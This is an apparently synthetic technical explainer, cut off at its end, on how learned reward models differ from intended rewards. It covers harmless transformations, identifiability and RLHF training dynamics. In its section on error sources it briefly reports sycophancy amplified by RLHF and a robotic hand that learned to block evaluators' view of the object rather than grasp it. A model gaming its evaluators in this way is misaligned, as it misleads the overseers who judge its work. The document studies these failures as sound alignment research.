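# Separating harmless reparametrization from real misspecification in learned reward models

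## What a reward model is, and how it can differ from the intended one

A reward model is a learned function that gives a score to an outcome, such as a move in an environment or a chatbot's response to a prompt. Developers learn this function from people's choices, because writing it by hand is often hopeless, and then train a system to produce outcomes that score well. Chess is an easy case, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has a formula like that for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The intended reward is the function that would express what the designers want, and usually no one can observe it.

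A learned reward will rarely match the intended one exactly. Part of the difference may be only a change of units or zero point, which statisticians call a reparametrization and which doesn't affect how a system trained on the reward behaves. A harmless transformation is a change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in a stated use. Misspecification is an error in the reward, or in the assumed link between reward and feedback, that no harmless transformation can remove.

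### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning is the study of systems that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the current situation. The system takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The reward function R assigns a number to each transition (s, a, s′). For a driver crossing a city, the state could be the current junction and the action the road out of it. The reward could combine minutes lost with how safe or pleasant the road is.

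A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward along a path, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. For example, if γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 delayed by two steps adds 8.1 to the return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Some problems also have terminal states, where the task ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) represents these as states that lead only back to themselves and give zero reward.

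For a chatbot, the setting often reduces to a single step. The state is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and the reward is one score r(x, y).

### Learning a reward from what people do

A reward model can be learned from demonstrations, which are recordings of behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the people recorded chose reasonably well, and looks for a reward that would make their behaviour likely. In the maximum-entropy version, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(total reward along the path), so better paths are more likely but worse ones still occur. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.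 However, many different rewards can explain the same trips. For example, doubling every reward does not change which route is best.

The other source is pairwise comparisons, the usual one for language models. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to many such picks and then trains the language model to score well on it. The link between scores and picks is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model:

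P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp r(x, y₁) turns this into σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Put another way, the log-odds of a pick equal the difference between the two scores. Training then uses maximum likelihood, meaning that it looks for the scores under which the recorded picks are most probable. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it, this comes to minimizing, on average over the data,

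loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another, and therefore the loss, depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose three reward models give the same two responses the made-up scores (2, 1), (7, 6) and (1, 2). The first two models have a gap of 1, so they predict that a rater picks the first response with probability σ(1), about 73%. The third has a gap of −1 and predicts 27%. If the rater does pick the first response, the loss is 0.31 under the first two models and 1.31 under the third. Comparisons between these two responses can't distinguish the first two models, however many are collected. A system that outputs the higher-scoring response would choose the first response under either of those models and the second response under the third.

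The extra 5 points are a per-prompt shift, an amount that depends on the prompt but not on the response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example with two contexts, low and high mileage, and a choice in each between keeping and replacing an engine. The recovered rewards differ from the originals by −0.76 at low mileage and +0.10 at high mileage, but every preference probability stays the same. Whether such a shift is harmless still depends on how the rewards are used. A filter that discards every response scoring below 3 would keep both responses if their scores were (7, 6) but discard both if their scores were (2, 1).

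### Four sources of error

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a critical survey, describes the standard way of fitting rewards as "a doubly-misspecified problem" because one person's values are hard to write as a reward function, and one function cannot represent a diverse society. In practice, people also use "misspecification" more broadly, and four sources of it are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes.

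**Labels that do not express the intended objective.** Raters may reward the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler can favour a confident answer that is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse raters who favour responses that agree with the user. The learned reward then gives higher scores to agreement, and optimizing against it can make the language model endorse false beliefs more often. *Open Problems* describes a robotic hand whose evaluators watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of toward the object. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only estimate the wrong reward more precisely.

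Even when evaluators have sensible values, a reward model can be wrong because it assumes **the wrong formula for how those values determine their choices**. In an example from *Open Problems*, option A is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but evaluators notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless, so they pick A in 60% of comparisons. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's, although the average judged value of B is 4.

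Xing (2026) models the same sort of failure in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. The log-odds that a rater picks one option over the other are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in reward the rater would see after full deliberation, β is the attention the rater gives the pair, and η is a default lean, for instance toward a familiar format. Bradley–Terry is the special case where η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

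There is some dispute about how much damage a wrong choice model does. For demonstrations, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed human model can produce large errors in the reward. The same paper finds conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, and in its experiments better human models consistently gave better rewards. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the assumption of perfectly optimal demonstrators tolerates no misspecification, while a Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, tolerates quite a range.

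The class of reward functions may be too narrow to include the intended one. A score r(x, y) does not depend on who is judging, yet *Open Problems* cites agreement rates of only 63 to 77% among annotators and between annotators and researchers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) observes that people can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons. No single set of scores reproduces such a cycle, though one could equally attribute it to a wrong choice model, since the distinction is partly a matter of convention. Rawat presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards restricted to linear functions of a candidate's features. Under that restriction, a standard Bradley–Terry fit can rank one candidate above another even though every voter ranks them the other way.

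**Plain estimation error** occurs because fitted scores are off by chance when data is finite. It is the only source of difference that more data of the same kind reliably removes, but the amount needed can be large. In Xing's model, telling which of two responses is better takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels, where β is how attentive the raters are and δ is the size of the gap between the responses, so raters who are half as attentive must supply four times as many labels.

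### Three kinds of difference

An auditor mostly needs to know whether a difference between the learned and intended rewards matters and whether the feedback could ever reveal it, rather than where the error came from. Skalse and colleagues' framework treats the feedback as one function of the reward and the intended use as another. Even unlimited feedback can only narrow the candidates down to all rewards that would have produced the same data. The remaining ambiguity is acceptable if all of those rewards give the same result in the intended use.

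Their framework can be extended, by inference, to cover wrong choice models as well, which gives three kinds of difference. A difference is *harmless for the use* if behaviour is the same as it would be under the intended reward. It is *harmful but invisible in the feedback* if behaviour is worse but the learned reward predicts the raters' choices perfectly. It is *harmful and visible in the feedback* if behaviour is worse and, with enough data, the predictions fail to match the choices.

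Xing's formula can generate all three. Suppose the intended rewards of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The numbers below are made up, but the last row follows the pattern of an example in the paper.

| Raters | Log-odds, A over B | B over C | A over C | Bradley–Terry scores for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally low attention to every pair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0: exact fit, right order |
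| The same, plus a liking for B's format | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0: exact fit, B wrongly first |
| Attention that varies between pairs | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No exact fit; the best one puts B first |

In the first row, the scores have shrunk to a tenth, which changes nothing for a system that outputs the top response. The second row is the worrying one, because unbiased raters who really preferred B would produce exactly the same log-odds, so the bias can't be detected from these comparisons. In the third row, every majority is correct, but the log-odds are inconsistent. The gaps from A to B and from B to C sum to 0.6, while the direct comparison of A and C gives 0.1. All three rows assume inattentive raters, so knowing the source of an error is not enough to tell which kind of difference it makes.

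### Null hypotheses, false alarms and power

Auditors use statistical tests to judge whether a visible difference stands out from chance. They start with a null hypothesis, a claim they keep unless the data are strong evidence against it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the null hypothesis is "raters pick the first response 73% of the time", and that they pick it 60 times in 100 comparisons. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that far off if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In this example, the p-value is below 1%.

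An auditor who rejects a model whenever the p-value falls below 5% will raise a false alarm in up to 5% of tests on a sound model, or about one in twenty. Power is the chance of detecting a real departure of a given size. If the true rate is 60%, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the departure nearly nine times in ten with 100 comparisons, but only about one time in six with 10. Failure to reject is therefore poor evidence that a model is sound when the test has low power. If a harmful difference does not show up in the feedback, a test on that same feedback has no power beyond its false-alarm rate, whatever the sample size.

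### Why score distances and benchmark accuracy cannot sort the cases

The distance between two sets of scores doesn't show whether the difference between them is harmless. In the earlier example, (7, 6) is 5 points from (2, 1) on each response and (1, 2) is only 1 point away, so choosing the closer model would mean rejecting the harmless one in favor of the reversed one. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and still order all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and order them in exactly opposite ways.

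Benchmark accuracy is the share of test examples in which the reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected ones, so shifts and changes of scale do not affect it. But it measures agreement with the labels. In the second row of the table, the biased scores match all three majorities, while the intended reward would match only two.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in a simplified setting that some reward errors barely affect training and that others speed it up, for example by keeping the system from stalling on mediocre responses. They also trained four language models against each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for the intended reward. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in the stand-in reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative,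 even for versions of accuracy designed to ignore harmless mistakes.

Benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance better in some uses than in others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its benchmark strongly predicts results when a system draws several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. For RLHF training, it also matters whether the reward model and the language model come from the same model family. One likely reason for the difference, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that during training the reward model scores only the language model's own responses, which may look quite unlike the benchmark's pairs.

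Even a distance designed to ignore harmless transformations can mislead if the auditor computes it on the wrong data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compares a reward learned from partly mislabelled comparisons with one learned from clean labels. The reward learned from mislabelled comparisons looked closer to the true reward on the data used for reward learning, but it was further away than the clean-label reward in the situations that the trained policy went on to visit.

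## Deciding which differences are harmless for the intended use

Whether a difference between two reward functions is harmless depends on what the reward is used for. Doubling every score that a reward model gives does not change the behavior of a system that shows users its highest-scoring response. But a language model fine-tuned on the doubled scores, with all other settings the same, will give its second-best answers less often.

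Skalse and colleagues treat the use as a function of the reward. It follows that if a change to the reward doesn't alter the output of one step, it can't affect later steps that work only from that output. If a pipeline begins by ranking responses and keeps only the ranking, then any change that preserves the ranking is harmless for the whole pipeline.

### Three changes that keep policies in the same order

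The most complete results are for Markov decision processes with fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor γ. In this setting, three kinds of change to the reward are harmless for comparing policies.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Returns are weighted sums of rewards, so they all scale by the same factor, and the better of two policies stays better.

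S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the reward is 2 either way. Changing the reward to 10 for A and −6 for B keeps the expected reward at 2. A policy chooses only the action, so it can't exploit the difference. Redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that never happen.

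Potential shaping uses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives a number to each state. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with high potential earns a bonus, and leaving that state costs about as much. It may look as if a large enough bonus could lure a policy anywhere, but the bonuses cancel. Over the first n steps of a path, shaping adds this to the return:

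[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each state in the middle of the path appears twice, with opposite signs. Only the two ends survive, so

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

On an infinite path, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded when there are finitely many states. This leaves G′ = G − Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states.

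If the task can end, Φ must be zero at every terminal state. In a made-up trip with γ = 0.9, a driver who takes the bridge earns 0 and then 10, a return of 9. A driver who takes the tunnel earns 4 and then 4, a return of 7.6. Suppose Φ is 3 at the start, 5 on the bridge, −10 in the tunnel and 0 at both destinations. The bridge rewards become 1.5 and 5, with a return of 6, and the tunnel rewards become −8 and 14, with a return of 4.6. Both returns drop by 3.

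Now suppose that the tunnel leads to its own destination, which has a potential of 5. The last tunnel reward rises by 4.5, bringing the tunnel's return to 8.65 and making it the better option. If the trip continued forever inside the terminal state, shaping would subtract 0.5 at every later step, and those deductions would exactly cancel the gain. Software that stops adding rewards when the episode ends leaves out these deductions, so the gain remains.

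Whether adding a constant c to every reward is harmless depends on the same condition. Adding c is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it's harmless in a task that never ends. In a task that can end, the potential is not zero at the terminal states, and the constant gives the system an incentive to make episodes longer (or shorter, if c is negative). An auditor who finds that a learned reward is off by a constant still has to check whether the task has terminal states.

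### Same order, or only the same winner

Combining potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution never changes which of two policies is better. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the converse as well, that if two rewards order all policies the same way, some combination of these transformations turns one into the other. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions.

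An informal argument shows why no other change to the reward preserves the ranking of policies. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all transitions, of the reward times how often the policy makes that transition, with later visits discounted. Returns are therefore linear in these frequencies, and the frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex set. If two linear functions rank every point of a convex set the same way, they differ on that set only by a positive factor and a constant. The factor is positive scaling. The constant is the return from a reward under which every policy does equally well. Under such a reward, the choice of action never matters, so the expected reward of each action in state s must be V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s) is the return from s onward. This is potential shaping with Φ = −V, up to redistribution.

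Many more changes are harmless if the developers need only the optimal policy. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when there is some function ψ of the state for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here ψ(s) is the best return obtainable from s under the new reward. Optimal actions have to reach it, while all other actions may fall short by any amount.

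As a made-up example, suppose that three actions are worth 3, 2 and 1 under the intended reward and 3, −50 and 2.9 under the learned one. A system that finds the best action behaves the same under both rewards, but one that misses it will choose the third action under the learned reward, although the second is worth twice as much under the intended one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that every environment, except those with one state and two actions, has a pair of rewards with the same optimal policies but different policy orderings.

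Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning in practice often has no guarantee of finding an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. This seems the right default for deep networks, because an auditor who relies on the larger class of transformations, which is only guaranteed to preserve optimal policies, is assuming that training will find one.

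Neither class includes every change that keeps individual rewards in the same order. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 3, and a gamble gives 5 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 2.5. Squaring the rewards preserves their order, but the safe action now gives 9 and the gamble averages 12.5, so the gamble becomes the better choice on average. When outcomes are random or rewards add up over time, the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order.

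### Fine-tuning a language model

For a chatbot that answers once, the prompt x is the starting state and the response y ends the episode. The state after the response is terminal, so its potential is zero and shaping adds only −Φ(x) to the score. A per-prompt shift is therefore potential shaping in a one-step task.

RLHF usually doesn't maximize the score alone. It also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, typically the same language model before this stage of training. For one prompt, the objective is

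Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where both sums run over all responses. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of drifting.

The best policy has a closed form, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, use as their baseline:

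π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving the formula for the score gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms with π_ref and leaves β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The policy affects only the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the optimum.

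Adding an amount c(x) to every response's score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the policy doesn't change. Multiplying all the scores by k instead has the same effect as dividing β by k, because both give exp(kr/β).

Suppose that the reference model gives two responses equal probability, that their rewards are 2 and 1, and that β = 1. The fine-tuned model then produces them with probabilities 73% and 27%. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, but tripling both rewards changes them to 95% and 5%.

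Per-prompt shifts are also the only harmless changes here, as long as β is fixed and the reference model gives every response some probability. If two rewards lead to the same π*, solving for each reward shows that they differ by β times the difference between their log Z(x) terms, which depends only on the prompt. Comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model can't determine these same per-prompt shifts, so not knowing each prompt's zero point doesn't matter for this use.

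Whether scaling every prompt's scores by the same factor is harmless depends on how the developers choose β. If they try several values and look at the resulting models, they will undo the scaling without noticing it. If they reuse β from an earlier reward model, tripling the scores will make the trained model drift much further from the reference. No single β can undo a scaling that varies between prompts. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for longer tasks. When a policy chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, shaping and redistribution leave it unchanged, but scaling does not.

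### Selection, standardized training and combined scores

**Best-of-n selection** draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing map is harmless, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. For example, changing scores of 2, 1 and 0 to 100, 1 and 0 has no effect. Any other change can alter the choice, because if it reverses two responses, the system will keep a different one whenever those two are the highest-scoring in a draw. This dependence on order may explain why accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, which also depends only on order, predicted best-of-n results better than RLHF results.

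**Group-standardized training** is the method of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each score rᵢ by

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Changing every score to ar + b, with a positive, turns the mean into a · mean + b and multiplies the standard deviation by a. Both changes cancel in Aᵢ, so each prompt may have its own a and b. A curved map is not harmless, even if it is increasing. The scores 2, 1 and 0 standardize to 1.22, 0 and −1.22, while 100, 1 and 0 give 1.41, −0.70 and −0.72, so training would now push the middle response down almost as hard as the worst one. Groups of two are an exception. As Vojnovic and Yun note, the standardized scores are then always 1 and −1, and only the order counts. (In code that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by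 zero, the cancellation is only approximate, and it fails for very small scores.)

When a method ignores many differences between reward models, it also can't use the information in those differences. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle trajectories, shows that dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation is equivalent to weighting each group by one over that deviation. This evens out the training signal when there is a single goal, but it can distort training when the designers meant the size of the rewards to express priorities. If a reward model separates responses widely on dangerous prompts and narrowly on trivial ones, standardizing makes the two kinds of prompt count equally.

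When **two rewards are added**, rescaling only one of them can change which response wins. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and response B scores 1 and 1.5. B wins by 2.5 to 2. Doubling the helpfulness scores, which would be harmless if they were the only reward, makes A win by 4 to 3.5. A per-prompt shift of either reward is still harmless for choosing or training on responses to one prompt, and so is scaling both rewards by the same positive number if the use tolerates scaling. Standardizing the sum doesn't help, because the relative scale of the rewards has already affected the ranking. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that the preferences GRPO induces can change under positive scaling and shifting of the separate rewards, and that normalizing each reward before adding them prevents this. But as *Plan-R1* describes, normalizing also removes any priority the designers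 had expressed through the scale.

Applying **one threshold to all prompts** compares scores across prompts, so a per-prompt shift can change the outcome, as it did for the filter in the previous section. With a fixed threshold, a change is harmless if every score stays on the same side of the threshold. If the developers reset the threshold afterwards, any strictly increasing map is harmless as long as it is the same for all prompts.

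| Use of the reward | Harmless changes | A change that is not harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering all policies in a fixed environment | Potential shaping, positive scaling, S′-redistribution | Lowering the reward of one suboptimal action |
| Finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment | All changes that keep the same actions optimal | Squaring rewards when outcomes are random |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning, β fixed | Per-prompt shifts | Tripling all scores |
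| KL-regularized fine-tuning, β retuned | Per-prompt shifts and one positive scaling for all prompts | A scaling that varies between prompts |
| Best-of-n selection | Any strictly increasing map, separately for each prompt | Reversing two responses |
| Group-standardized training, groups of three or more | Positive scaling and shift, separately for each prompt | A curved increasing map |
| Group-standardized training, groups of two | Any strictly increasing map, separately for each prompt | Reversing two responses |
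| Adding a second reward, all responses to one prompt | Per-prompt shifts; the same scaling of both rewards if the use tolerates scaling | Scaling one of the rewards |
| One fixed threshold across prompts | Changes that keep every score on its side of the threshold | A per-prompt shift that crosses it |

For uses that involve a single reward and one prompt at a time, the classes of harmless differences are nested. Every per-prompt shift is a case of scaling and shifting, which is a case of an increasing map. A difference that is harmless for KL-regularized fine-tuning is therefore also harmless for best-of-n selection, but one that is harmless for best-of-n may well matter for fine-tuning. Developers can easily miss such a difference because they often try out a reward model with best-of-n, which needs no training run.

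### When the environment changes

The results for Markov decision processes assume that developers use the learned reward in the same environment where they showed the difference was harmless. Suppose the learned reward gives an action 10 or −6, depending on the outcome, while the intended reward always gives it 2. If the chance of the good outcome falls from 50% to 25%, the action's average learned reward drops from 2 to −2, while its intended reward is still 2. An alternative worth 1 now ranks higher under the learned reward.

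Skalse and colleagues prove that an S′-redistribution that was harmless before the transition probabilities change can make expected rewards arbitrarily wrong afterwards. For any expected rewards chosen for the affected state–action pairs, some such redistribution produces exactly those values after the change. Skalse and Abate (2024) add that the learned and intended rewards are not guaranteed to agree on the optimal policy even if the change is tiny and confined to one state.

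This is possible because redistribution has no size limit. Rewards of 502 and −498 also average 2 at even odds, but at 51:49 odds the average rises to 12. This suggests that an auditor can limit the damage by checking the range of the learned rewards, since an action's expected reward can change by at most that range times the amount of probability that has shifted (here 1,000 × 0.01 = 10).

Potential shaping survives a change of dynamics, because the telescoping sum makes no use of transition probabilities. It does depend on the discount factor. If the shaping used γ₁ and the developers later train with γ₂, the terms no longer cancel, and the return keeps an extra

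(γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …],

which pays the system for visiting states with high potential, or for avoiding them. Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee of correct optimal policies fails for any change of discount factor, however small, unless actions have no effect on where the system goes.

Making the reward depend only on the state and the action avoids redistribution, but such a reward can still contain γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). This term is shaping averaged over the old transition probabilities, and it will stop cancelling when those probabilities change. A chatbot that answers once doesn't have this problem, since the prompt and response fix the outcome. The problem can arise in a longer conversation, where the next state includes the user's reply and different users reply differently. Both points are inferences from the theory, not findings about deployed systems.

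### When learning is slow

The classes for policies and for KL-regularized fine-tuning describe where training ends up if it runs to completion, but RLHF typically stops after a few passes through the prompts. A change to the reward that wouldn't affect the fully trained policy can still have a large effect on the policy when training stops early.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses this through the reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of a model's likely responses lie. To be exact, it is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the language model. The main theorem gives a minimum for the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a set amount:

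time ≥ constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

If the reward variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum learning time is 10 times longer. When a language model's likely responses all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, and the proof shows that the higher derivatives are too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The bound applies to progress on the intended reward as well as on the learned one. Because the theorem gives only a lower bound on learning time, higher variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

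Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the variance. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies the variance by c², so scores that shrink to a tenth, as they did for the inattentive raters in the previous section, have a hundredth of the variance. Developers can easily fix this by rescaling the scores. It is harder to fix a reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to produce. The paper proves that training on such a model can be arbitrarily slow, even compared with training on a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. The proof of this comparison covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

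In the experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for the intended reward. They trained five reward models on different mixes of data and built another by compressing the stand-in's scores without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale so that a change of units could not affect the results.

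The squeezed model had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The five trained models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but were only 59 to 66% accurate on the language model's own responses. Training on the squeezed scores raised the stand-in reward much more slowly than training on scores from less accurate models. Across the reward models, the gain after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

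For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training even on the stand-in reward. The advantage didn't last, because with longer training on an imperfect model, the stand-in reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Variance also depends on the language model being trained. In a further experiment with publicly available reward models, the best choice differed from one language model to the next. An auditor therefore can't certify that a difference is harmless for learning speed by looking at the reward model alone.

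Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, tried to exploit this result by adjusting the scores within each group of responses to maximize their variance while keeping the average, the order and the permitted range. They report that GRPO trains significantly more efficiently this way. But the method allows ties, so it preserves the order only weakly. The optimal adjustment pushes the top scores to the maximum and the bottom scores to the minimum, with at most one value in between. For four equally likely responses with made-up scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, it gives 1, 1, 0.2 and 0, so the best response can no longer be distinguished from the second best. That may be worthwhile early in training, but the transformation is not harmless for any use that has to tell those two apart.

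Later methods use the idea that learning needs variation in reward to choose prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes some that drop prompts on which a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and others that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

Variance also doesn't fully determine whether a difference is harmless. Shang and colleagues show that a difference can preserve the order of all policies and still slow training down. In their simplified setting, a response's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the current average. A mediocre response that is already common can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one that is rare. They simulated a case where the best response scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Training first concentrated probability on the mediocre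 response and stalled there. When they lowered its score to −1, training went straight to the best response. Wrong scores for responses that the model almost never gives had hardly any effect.

They also tested whether to give partial credit, a choice that developers face. Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model, had to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a full point for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. A response that satisfies both is optimal under either version, so the difference is harmless for finding an optimal policy. But when one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, it could learn only that one when trained with half points, and both when trained with the all-or-nothing reward. In some further runs with unequal constraints, training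 succeeded with half points and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both versions tended to work well.

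## Working out what the feedback cannot reveal

Two reward models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choice probabilities in every comparison. Any dataset of those comparisons is equally likely under both models, so no test on those comparisons can distinguish them. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and feedback almost never identifies a reward in this sense.

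An auditor can work out beforehand whether the ambiguity in the feedback matters by comparing two classes of rewards. The feedback class contains every reward that would have produced the same feedback as the intended one, and the use class contains every reward that leads to the same behaviour in the intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if the feedback class lies inside the use class. Otherwise, no test on the same data can show that the learned reward will lead to the intended behaviour.

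For example, if Bradley–Terry comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, they determine the rewards for that prompt up to an added constant. The unknown constants don't affect best-of-n selection, but they do matter when one reward threshold is applied across prompts. Working out the feedback class requires no data, only an assumption about how rewards produce feedback. If that assumption is wrong, the feedback class is wrong too.

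### One person in one environment

Econometricians study this problem with models of dynamic discrete choice. A manager might decide every month whether to keep a bus engine or replace it, weighing the immediate reward, the later consequences and private circumstances that the economist can't see. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows. If the private circumstances act as independent random shocks with a Gumbel distribution (a standard choice that keeps the algebra simple), the manager chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a).

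Inverse reinforcement learning has a model called maximum causal entropy, in which people receive a bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching units the two models give identical probabilities for all behaviour. In both, taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Behaviour therefore reveals how much better one action is than another in the same state. It doesn't reveal how much of that advantage comes from the immediate reward and how much from the future. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent choice probabilities, which leaves one free number per state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write out all the solutions. For any function v of the state, the reward

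r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

reproduces the observed policy exactly, where λ is the weight on the entropy bonus. Setting v to zero gives r = λ log π(a|s), which explains everything the person does by present tastes and nothing by plans.

The free part is potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. It changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it cancels in the difference above. Kang traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice when the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known.

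### Why a perfect fit can fail in a new environment

A hypothetical driver chooses between a bridge road and a tunnel road, with no discounting. The roads themselves are worth 0 to the driver, but the stretch after the bridge is worth 3 and the stretch after the tunnel is worth 2. The log-odds of taking the bridge road are 1, so the driver takes it 73% of the time. A reward of 1 for the bridge road and 0 for everything else fits these choices equally well.

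Now suppose roadworks swap the two destinations. The real driver would take the tunnel road 73% of the time, because it now leads to the better stretch. The other reward still predicts the bridge road 73% of the time, because its value for that road includes the value of the road's old destination. As the previous section explained, the shaping in a reward for each state and action is averaged over the old transitions, so it no longer cancels when the transitions change.

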